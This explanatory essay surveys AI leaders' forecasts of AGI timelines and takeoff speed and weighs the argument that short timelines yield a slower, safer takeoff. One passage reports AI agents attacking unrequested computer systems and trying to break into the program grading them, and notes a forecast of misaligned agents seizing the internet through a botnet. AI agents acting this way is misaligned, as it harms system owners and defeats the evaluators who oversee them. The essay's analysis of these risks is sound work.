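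Altman's 2025 definitions lengthen the takeoff by counting from that year's research tools, and shorten it by calling the first superhuman scientific discoveries superintelligence. With both definitions, the takeoff would run from about June 2025 to around the autumn of 2027, a little over two years. That fits the "small number of years" he had mentioned in January, but the transition he discussed with Fridman was a different one, which began with AGI.

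Even allowing for all this, their beliefs changed. Altman said so in India. He had also expected humans to drive the research for a long time, but later wanted a common limit on how fast AI may take it over. A new definition of AGI would not explain that shift. Pachocki says his timeline changed. In 2023 he was thinking about what he would see in his lifetime, and by 2026 he was thinking about the next few years.

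### How much weight the statements can bear

Altman and Pachocki see systems that outsiders don't. Altman told the Stripe audience that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about eight months before releasing it. During that time, almost nobody outside the company knew what it could do. When people with this access become more worried about speed, they may be responding to results that won't be public for months. Pachocki wrote that he based his expectation on internal results.

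Altman also recalled that during those months the staff would walk the halls wondering whether they were in a "collective psychosis", because they had no outside feedback to keep them sane. They turned out to be right about GPT-4, but the story is still a reason for caution, because a group that is wrong about an unreleased model would have the same trouble finding out.

OpenAI also gains from what its leaders say. Altman told the same audience that building enough computing power would be the most expensive infrastructure project in history, and investors are more willing to pay for it if they expect enormous progress soon. Researchers are also more willing to join OpenAI if they expect this. Altman's 2023 forecast of a slow takeoff helped the company too, because OpenAI was moving fast and could use the forecast to argue that doing so was safe. Since both forecasts suited OpenAI when Altman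 made them, we can't correct for his interests by assuming that takeoff will be slower than he says.

Statements that could hurt the company's business deserve more weight. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", which could worry investors because OpenAI's business depends on scaling. Altman's call for limits could restrict what OpenAI can sell. It could also help the company, since common limits would restrain its competitors and a firm that helps write the rules can write them to suit itself. The warnings did not stop OpenAI from promoting its products. In September, days after a warning he called sobering, Altman was promoting Astra to founders as "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", The Next Web reported.

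How the company uses its researchers is better evidence of what its leaders believe. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but had not made this a priority, because work on recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research was more urgent. Giving up some progress in mathematics suggests that the leaders sincerely expect recursive self-improvement soon. But he also wrote that OpenAI works towards it because the company sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A company afraid of falling behind would do the same even if it thought success was many years off.

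His forecast is partly a plan, which OpenAI is spending heavily to carry out. That spending makes the forecast more likely to come true but less useful as independent evidence of how hard the problem is. Altman and Pachocki also work from much the same internal results, so their agreement should add only a little to the confidence that either would justify alone.

In the December interview, Altman said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. Sanders reports that Altman couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, which begins ten months after OpenAI's target date for the automated researcher.

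## Public statements by leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has used the same definition of advanced AI since 2024, so his statements are easier to compare over time than Altman's. He dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer, and it can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, so a takeoff that starts at AGI would already be under way when AI met it.

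### What intelligence can't hurry

In the 2024 essay Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. He then set the date aside and asked what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards. He rejected the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, and also the idea that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he expected extra intelligence to be of little use wherever something else was scarce. He listed five things that could hold it back:

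- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead, however clever the predictor.
- People have laws, habits and rules for clinical trials, and a well-behaved AI would respect them.
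- Physical laws limit how many transistors fit on a chip and how little energy a computation can use.

Amodei expected AI to eventually find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. He guessed that having many more talented researchers could speed up biology's most important discoveries at least tenfold. One of his reasons was that biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Overall, he forecast that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*).

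That is a forecast of what Davidson calls impact takeoff, in a field where the limits are unusually tight. They are much looser for a cyberattack, which needs no animals or clinical trials. AI research is in between, because an AI can rewrite code in seconds but a large training run takes months. AI's abilities could therefore grow very quickly even if all five limits hold. Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but he thought the effect on the wider world would be smaller than people imagined, because the same limits would apply.

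### From a forecast of acceleration to a report of it

Amodei published his next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. He wrote that there had been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do, even as the public's mood changed. Three years earlier AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and now some of the strongest engineers he knew were giving it almost all their coding. He thought that if the trend continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

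He also thought future progress would probably outpace the trend. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, which was already speeding up work on the next models, and AI might be only one to two years away from building its next generation by itself. He saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years, and a very strong chance within the next few.

This forecast barely changed his date. At Davos in January 2025 he had predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, according to a report that Kanchwala cites in *'It's Soon'*. Both forecasts point to a period from early 2027 to early 2028. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, he again put the country of geniuses a few years away. He seems to have meant by the title that progress is close to reaching human level and passing it, not that it is about to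 stop.

Amodei's account of the pace of AI progress changed during 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In January he had predicted that this feedback loop would accelerate, and by September he said it had. He didn't quantify "drastically", which could mean 1.5 times as fast or five times as fast, so measuring the change requires Anthropic's internal data. In November he repeated the claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing, "Everything is happening faster" (Amodei, 2026).

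Amodei was also worried by a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a similarly misaligned group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast will be hard to score because he wrote that such a group "could" be capable of this, which may be true even if no such attack happens.

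Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the same loop in an October 2025 essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He wrote that AI was at first useless for developing AI, later made programmers slightly faster, and by 2025 was improving parts of the next system with growing autonomy. Clark didn't yet call this self-improving AI. He asked where it would be in another year or two, but he didn't answer the question or estimate how fast the process would go.

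### Smooth progress and sudden danger

Amodei can believe in both smooth progress and sudden danger because the harm AI can do need not grow at the same rate as its abilities. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the attack about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore take attacks from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

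The number of copies also matters, because Amodei's definition of powerful AI specifies that the computers used to train it can then run millions of instances of it. A company could finish training a model that is only somewhat better than the last one and soon have an enormous workforce at the new level. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in about 2027, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take.

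Change can also seem sudden because institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay, Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He estimates that governments' early moves were at least a year behind the technology.

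In the same essay he warns that AI "could suddenly confer enormous power" on whoever controls it. One of his examples is an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse. The timing in this case depends on when a government or company chooses to use the technology, which might improve gradually for years beforehand, partly in secret.

None of this requires AI to jump above its earlier trend, so Amodei expects what is usually called continuous progress. The acceleration he reported in September fits that view if progress sped up without a jump. But it makes the word "unyielding" less useful for planning, because if the rate of improvement can change drastically within a few months, extending the past trend will give dates that are too late.

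His two best-known estimates are also compatible. One is that AI, once powerful, might do a century's work in medicine in 5 to 10 years, and the other is that AI might become able to do a particular kind of harm online in 6 to 12 months. Together they imply that the dangers that need only computers would come before most of the benefits that need laboratories and patients.

### Google DeepMind: a nearer date, and little about what follows

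Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stepped down as its head in August 2026 to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet. He said then that AGI was "close at hand", according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected it in two to three years (2028 or 2029) and that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

For a long time Hassabis said AGI was at least five to ten years away, as 程 (2026) recalls in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Earlier in 2026 he was saying three to five. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures, so exactly how his estimate changed is uncertain, but it has clearly shortened, and by more than the passing of time would explain. A forecast of three to five years at the start of 2026 runs to early 2031, while the October forecast runs only to late 2029.

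Hassabis would call a system AGI only if it had the full range of human cognitive abilities, including original thought, and he has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. In Kanchwala's version, developers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In 程's version, the cut-off is 1901 and the targets are Einstein's papers of 1905. A system could be superhuman at programming and most of mathematics and still fail either version. When Hassabis and Amodei give similar dates, they may not be predicting the same event.

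According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), Hassabis said at Stanford's business school in June that AI would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, a century of change in a decade. Amodei had used the same ratio for biology, but Hassabis applied it to society as a whole. His statement is about the speed of AI's effects and doesn't cover how long AI would take to go from AGI to superintelligence. Hassabis also spoke to the *Journal* about slow improvement followed by a sharp leap, but InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) presents this as a comparison with scientific progress, so it is not a forecast of takeoff.

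His successor as head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has said more about the mechanism, naming recursive self-improvement as a major reason for the laboratory's recent progress and quicker releases. AI systems are helping scientists to design, train and debug later ones, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This supports Amodei's claim that the loop has started across the industry. But more frequent releases are a poor measure of the loop's strength, since a company can release more often by making each release smaller.

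Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new technical approaches, better coordination among many AI agents, and recursive self-improvement (Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*). If he is right, weaker-than-expected self-improvement would slow a takeoff but not necessarily stop it.

Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, has changed his date much less than Hassabis. Around 2010 he predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. In December 2025, on the company's podcast, he still gave even odds that "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, would arrive by 2028. He expected full AGI, which would also match the most exceptional human achievements, several years later. Many forecasters count the period between the two as part of takeoff.

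Legg also argued that AI would not stop at the human level. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can use 200 megawatts, ten million times as much. Signals also travel far faster in a computer than in a brain. The comparison suggests that AI could far exceed human intelligence, but does not show how quickly that will happen.

### Zuckerberg, Musk and LeCun

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and said superintelligence was in sight, but gave no date. That September he said on a podcast that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that it would be worse to prepare for superintelligence in five years and find that it was possible in three. Three years was a risk he wanted to prepare for, not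 his central forecast.

Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. He said it would probably be smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. A takeoff between those two points would last three to five years, which is close to what many people now call slow. He named electricity as the main limit on how much AI the world can run.

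In March 2024 Musk had expected AI to surpass any single human in 2025 and all humans combined by 2029. Less than two years later, he had postponed both dates by one or two years, leaving the gap between them about the same. The second milestone is an unusual end point for takeoff because the combined intelligence of all AI depends on the number of chips as well as on how intelligent each system is. If factories and power stations were built too slowly, individual AI systems could be far superhuman before AI reached that milestone.

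Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, is the best-known dissenter from short timelines among people who have led research at a large AI company. He told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. In his view, language models don't learn how the physical world works, lack lasting memory and can't really plan. He said researchers would have to invent systems with these abilities and then make them work together. He also said that AGI would arrive gradually rather than in a single event.

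Language models have since achieved more than LeCun's argument led many people to expect. Amodei points out that they could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the major AI companies. This is evidence against LeCun's date for human-level AI, but weaker evidence against his view of speed, since progress could be gradual even if it comes much sooner than he thought.

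### The statements side by side

"No takeoff speed" marks the speakers who have given a date for advanced AI but no duration for the step from there to superintelligence.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Expected arrival | Expected speed | Stated mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Early 2026 and December 2026 | "Eve of the singularity" | Faster than he originally thought | AI that improves AI, with more computing power |
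| Pachocki (OpenAI) | October 2025 and September 2026 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Recent pace could last until AI improves itself; no figure after that | Computing power, then self-improvement |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | January and September 2026 | Powerful AI possibly in one to two years, very likely within a few | "Drastically faster" since summer 2026; no duration | AI builds the next generation of AI |
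| Clark (Anthropic) | October 2025 | No date | No duration | AI improves parts of its successor |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | June and October 2026 | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | **No takeoff speed**; a century of social change in a decade | AI speeds up science |
| Kavukcuoglu (Google DeepMind) | November 2026 | No date | Already faster; no duration | AI helps scientists build later systems |
| Legg (Google DeepMind) | December 2025 | Even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 | **No takeoff speed**; some years from minimal to full AGI | Computers have far more power and faster signals than brains |
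| Zuckerberg (Meta) | July 2025 | Superintelligence "in sight"; no date | Self-improvement "slow for now" | AI systems improve themselves |
| Musk (xAI) | January 2026 | Smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027 | Three to five years more to surpass all humans combined | More computing, limited by electricity |
| LeCun (formerly Meta) | March 2024 | At least a decade away | Gradual | New kinds of AI that learn how the world works |

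Every leader who names a date for advanced AI, except LeCun, puts it before 2030. They agree much less about the speed of the transition, mainly because so few of them have given a figure for it. Only Musk gives dates for both the start and the end of the transition. People who say that the heads of AI companies expect a fast takeoff are often relying on forecasts that it will start early.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

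Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that favour its own business. After Clark's essay in October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". LeCun had made a similar accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in 2023.

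The charge is plausible. A company that seems about to build a country of geniuses can raise money easily, and a large company can afford audits that would bankrupt a small one. The AI Daily Brief reports that in 2026 nearly every major technology company signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, and that Anthropic did not. Free models compete with the ones Anthropic sells, but someone who sincerely expected dangerous abilities within a year would also hesitate to support models that nobody can recall after release.

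Anthropic's defenders reply that it now makes sacrifices for its views. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. On 30 November he announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making later models more capable.

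In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to the Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a large sacrifice of future profit would normally lower the share price.

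The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. He compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, so the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for each model.

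Forecasters at the AI Futures Project welcomed the essay but think it doesn't go far enough. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and they think reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These objections concern how much the measures would improve safety. Even if the measures offer poor protection, they can be decent evidence that Amodei means what he says, because a delay can cost a company a great deal while giving the world very little extra time.

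They are nonetheless modest evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. A chief executive who gives up six weeks of training because he expects a fast takeoff may also be sincere but wrong about the takeoff.

Regulatory capture also can't explain all the short timelines. Hassabis moved his date closer in the same interview where he argued that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". More than 1,100 people who work in AI signed a letter in 2026 asking the United States to help pace AI development, so chief executives aren't the only ones who are worried. The incentive to impress investors is harder to rule out, because Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk all share it. LeCun also has an interest, because his new company is betting that language models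 are the wrong route to human-level AI.

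## The argument that short timelines and a slow takeoff are safest

In his 2023 essay, Altman gave two reasons for thinking that AGI would be safer if it came soon. Companies would find it easier to coordinate, and takeoff would probably be slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would leave more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe.

Hadshar and Lintz published a much fuller version in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. They had no contact with OpenAI's leaders and did not fully accept the argument themselves, but in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* they tried to write something that Altman would recognise as his own reasoning. The argument has four steps:

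1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow and continuous if AGI comes early.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. People can get through an early, slow takeoff safely.

Hadshar and Lintz defend early arrival only as a way of getting a slower takeoff. They write that a long timeline with a slow takeoff looks even safer than a short one, because it offers just as much time during takeoff and more time beforehand. If hurrying doesn't slow the takeoff, it only takes away years of preparation.

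### Why the argument needs all four steps

The main argument for a slow takeoff is that it gives people more time to respond, but gradual improvement, without sudden jumps, would help even if takeoff were fairly quick. Researchers hope to use each generation of AI to align the next, for example by having GPT-5 help with GPT-6. This is more likely to work if the new model is only somewhat more capable than the one checking it. Hadshar and Lintz admit that a slow takeoff also has a drawback, because it gives more companies and governments time to build powerful systems. They thought a short timeline would partly make up for this, since the leading developers would probably still be the same few Western companies.

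One of the two reasons to expect an early takeoff to be slower is that those companies could more easily agree to go slowly. In 2023 there were only a handful of them, all Western, and most openly supported safety research. Training a leading model took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. Hadshar and Lintz expected these conditions to get worse as profits attracted competitors and staff left to start rival firms. The other reason is compute overhang.

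Even if hurrying does slow the takeoff, the years lost beforehand could matter more than the months gained. So the argument also depends on takeoff time being especially valuable. During that time, alignment researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, legislators could respond to problems they had seen, and ordinary people could get used to AI by using it.

The last step is necessary because the safest of Altman's four cases might still be deadly. Hadshar and Lintz say they understand this part least, because neither has technical expertise in alignment. They suggest that companies might slow down together once a test revealed a dangerous ability, and that AI assistants might do much of the alignment research. People would still have to check the assistants' work, but Hadshar and Lintz expect checking to be much easier than doing the research. One reader replied that this stops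 being true once the AI is smarter than the people checking it.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody is yet using for the largest AI systems. The term has two common meanings. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, it means that enough computers already exist to run many powerful AI systems when someone writes the software. Suppose the first AGI needs $1 million worth of chips per copy. A company with $1 billion worth of chips can run 1,000 copies. If AGI arrives after chips have become 50 times cheaper, $1 billion worth of chips can run 50,000 copies, and all of them could start doing AI research in the same week.

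AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* instead uses "overhang" to mean how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems, especially by training larger models, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. A halt in training could create this kind of overhang. Suppose the largest feasible training run grows fourfold a year, which is close to the past rate. The computing power used to train AI models grew roughly a hundred-millionfold between 2010 and early 2024, or a little under fourfold a year.

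| Largest training run (present size = 1) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Halt until year 3, feasible size still grows fourfold a year | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Halt until year 3, feasible size grows 1.5-fold a year | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |

If companies keep getting chips at the old rate, they can train a model with 64 times the computing power after three years, with or without the halt. But after a halt they make that jump in one step, without having built or studied the models in between. Demis Hassabis made a similar argument when he explained why he hadn't signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He said that after a ten-year moratorium, a programming prodigy in his parents' garage would have a home computer with the power of a data centre.

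If the halt cuts growth to 1.5-fold a year, the first run afterwards is about 3.4 times larger, less than the usual fourfold increase in a year. Even if fourfold growth resumes at once, companies reach the 64-fold run about two years late. This halt delays AI without causing a jump, so the overhang argument against halting depends on how fast the supply of chips grows during the halt.

The 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* predicts that growth would slow a lot, because AI companies would buy fewer chips, chip makers would invest less in new factories and designs, and fewer people would enter the field. It also points out that laboratories need time to use up an overhang. If that took two years, and the takeoff would otherwise have lasted two years, they would lose no time working with advanced models.

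One reader answered that a realistic halt would cover only the largest training runs. Companies would keep buying chips to run existing models, and hobbyists would keep making those models more efficient. He put the increase after three years at about 32,000-fold, from 64-fold better hardware, 64-fold better software and budgets eight times as large. The hardware figure is too high. It assumes three generations of graphics card, each four times as good as the last, but Nvidia released the two cards he cited as an example about two years apart. At that rate, hardware would improve eightfold in three years.

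His point about existing models has become stronger since then. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman said that OpenAI's entire data-centre programme still wouldn't be enough to meet demand for ChatGPT. With so much unmet demand, halting training alone would do little to reduce chip orders. But a government worried about overhang could also limit chip production, which would lengthen timelines without leaving a stock of unused chips.

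There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up suddenly after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case in which an outside event stopped progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when someone put a jet engine in a car, and even then the record didn't quite return to its old trend.

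The land speed record is a poor model for AI in one respect. Record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engines kept improving without them. But AI accounts for a large share of the demand for advanced chips, so a pause might slow their improvement. Temporary bans also tend to be followed by other restrictions. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary stop to recombinant DNA experiments, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. These precedents make a 64-fold jump less likely, but none of them involved a product that companies were so eager to build.

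Altman's claim was about late arrival in general, which doesn't require a halt. If laboratories keep using every chip they can get, an AGI built in 2040 may arrive with no spare computing power for a larger training run. An overhang would exist only if they had stopped scaling up, or if AGI had depended on a discovery that suddenly made existing chips far more useful. Early arrival can leave an overhang too. If someone had built AGI in 2023, its owners could have multiplied their spending on chips many times over within a few years, since AI companies did that even without AGI.

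### How much more a later month must be worth

Suppose that hurrying makes takeoff start 12 months earlier and last 4 months longer. Hurrying is then a good trade only if a month during takeoff is worth more than three times as much as a month before it.

The number of months a pause would gain or lose and the relative value of a later month are both guesses. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post estimated that a pause gains six months now and loses three later. At that rate, avoiding the pause is worthwhile if a later month is worth more than two earlier ones. Another reader thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months before it, which would easily justify avoiding the pause.

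These thresholds apply only if the gain is certain. If hurrying has an even chance of adding four months to the takeoff and otherwise adds nothing, the expected gain is two months, and a later month must be worth more than six earlier ones for hurrying to be worthwhile. The value of a month also depends on who is using it. A researcher who needs to test a nearly dangerous model may get little from an extra year without one. A diplomat negotiating a treaty may need several years regardless of what the models can do, and would lose badly from the trade.

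In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a mathematical model of the idea that time for safety research is worth more later. In his model, safety research progresses moderately until AGI exists, then speeds up in a "safety windfall" because researchers can finally study the real system and use it to help them. He assumes very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

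This argument supports hurrying only if someone can enforce the pause. A company that rushes to AGI and then deploys it immediately because a competitor is a month behind gets almost none of the windfall. Separately from the overhang argument, Bostrom favors speed because he counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and assumes that a successful superintelligence could raise life expectancy to around 1,400 years. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much longer delays to reduce the risk of extinction.

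### Companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff

The most direct objection is that takeoff speed depends mainly on the technology. If AI research is easy for AI to speed up, takeoff will be fast even if every company wants it to be slow. A reader made this objection to Hadshar and Lintz, and a reply conceded that companies probably have more direct control over timelines than over takeoff speed. Companies that choose to hurry may therefore not get a slower takeoff.

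The same reader estimated the odds of survival. In a world where the technology permits a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, he gave humanity a 1 percent chance without hurrying and 0 percent with it. In a world where overhang matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky, he thought hurrying would raise the chance from 5 percent to 50 percent. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance is about 25 percent with hurrying and 3 percent without. Nearly all of that difference comes from his assumption that hurrying would help so much in the second world. Someone who doubts that hurrying would slow the takeoff has no reason to accept that assumption.

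Faster work now may also speed up later work. A popular product brings in money, which pays for chip factories and data centres that open during the takeoff, and it leads rivals to invest too. Programming tools that help today's researchers will also help later ones. If hurrying takes 12 months from the period before takeoff and another 2 from the takeoff itself, it is a net loss, however much more valuable time during the takeoff is. A similar objection applies to the overhang argument, since a pause that discourages investment would leave fewer chips for the takeoff than a boom would.

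OpenAI has been working to produce such a boom. In February 2024, a year after Altman's essay, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In 2025 OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in deals for computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman told an audience at a data-centre site in Abilene, Texas, that the site was "just a small fraction of what we're building". If a shortage of chips would keep the takeoff slow, OpenAI's heavy spending makes a fast takeoff more likely.

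Altman could reply that an overhang consists of unused chips, and OpenAI uses its chips as soon as it gets them. That answers the worry about idle chips, but a company can also switch chips from one job to another. If it uses a tenth of its computing power for its largest training run and the rest for customers, it could make the run ten times larger by turning its customers away. If it developed an AI that could replace its researchers, it could run many copies on the computers that had been serving customers. Building more data centres would make both increases larger.

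### Soares on learning from weak systems

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, commented on a draft of Altman's essay and later published his comments. He agreed with much of it, including that unusual caution is needed and that the final stages of the transition could go quickly.

Soares didn't think that OpenAI's plan would help much with those final stages. OpenAI wanted to release successively stronger systems and learn from each one, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Soares described the plan he had heard for slowing the takeoff as "do continuous deployment and hope to learn something". He expected people to have only one shot anyway, because he expected sharp changes that have little to do with how often a company releases products. A company might release 20 chatbots and correct the faults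 in each, and still have no experience with an AI capable of taking over.

Soares also disputed the claim that alignment research needs ever more capable models. He thought that if progress had stopped in early 2023, researchers would still have had "many years' worth of alignment work" to do on existing systems, especially in understanding how they worked internally. If so, a month in 2023 was more useful for alignment research than Altman's argument implies. Soares suspected that the case for releasing weak systems was partly a rationalisation for carrying on with enjoyable work. By his account, Altman reworded some passages to leave room for other views but did not change his mind on the main disagreements.

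### Alexander on "burning timeline"

Scott Alexander accepted more of the reasoning but doubted that OpenAI could act on it. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he compared OpenAI's essay to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to follow environmentalists' advice once climate change becomes a real threat, but doesn't mention drilling less now.

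Alexander complained that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by speeding up the arrival of dangerous AI. He noted that the expected date of superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2043 to 2031 in about a year. That left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he thought forecasters had probably overreacted. He also argued that a company that believed in gradual adjustment would release a model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and was about to announce GPT-4.

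Alexander then suggested better arguments that OpenAI might have in mind. One was that research now would reduce overhang by using up the easy software improvements, so that a slightly superhuman AI could not find them all at once and leap ahead. Another was that hurrying might lengthen the time between the first frightening accident and the truly dangerous systems, which matters because five months might be too short for a serious response, while five years would be enough.

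The remaining argument was about the race between careful and careless developers. If the careful ones are two years ahead, they can use that lead to slow down only once. They should therefore keep going at full speed until just before AI becomes dangerous, when the extra two years would be most useful to alignment researchers.

Alexander doubted that anyone could hold such a lead. Within a few months of OpenAI's advances in language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable systems, and start-ups soon matched its image generator. The alignment researchers he had spoken to said existing models already gave them as much work as they could handle. He also thought the plan required too many people to behave well later. Companies would have to use their lead for safety instead of selling profitable products, and governments would have to respond sensibly to a crisis. If any of them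 failed, the plan would have used up the early years without gaining any later ones.

### The 2023 premises in 2026

The number of leading companies has not grown sharply, as Hadshar and Lintz feared it might. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, still counts only "a handful". This is weak support for hurrying, because the group stayed small while AI advanced quickly, and nobody knows whether it would have grown if progress had been slower.

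The Western lead is much less secure than the two-year lead Alexander imagined, which would have allowed a much longer slowdown. By late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap to models that Western companies have not released is probably wider. But Western companies would probably lose the lead if they stopped for six months and Chinese companies didn't, unless the Chinese companies depend heavily on copying them.

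The companies still appear unusually cautious in their statements, but not in their conduct. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post quoting the statement, points out that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called for slower progress that September, but also describes the companies as in "an outright race".

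OpenAI's charter makes a firmer promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In January 2026, Amodei saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years, and OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in December. That doesn't necessarily break the promise, since a decent chance may be less than even and OpenAI may not consider Anthropic the right kind of rival. Alexander had asked in 2023 who would decide such questions.

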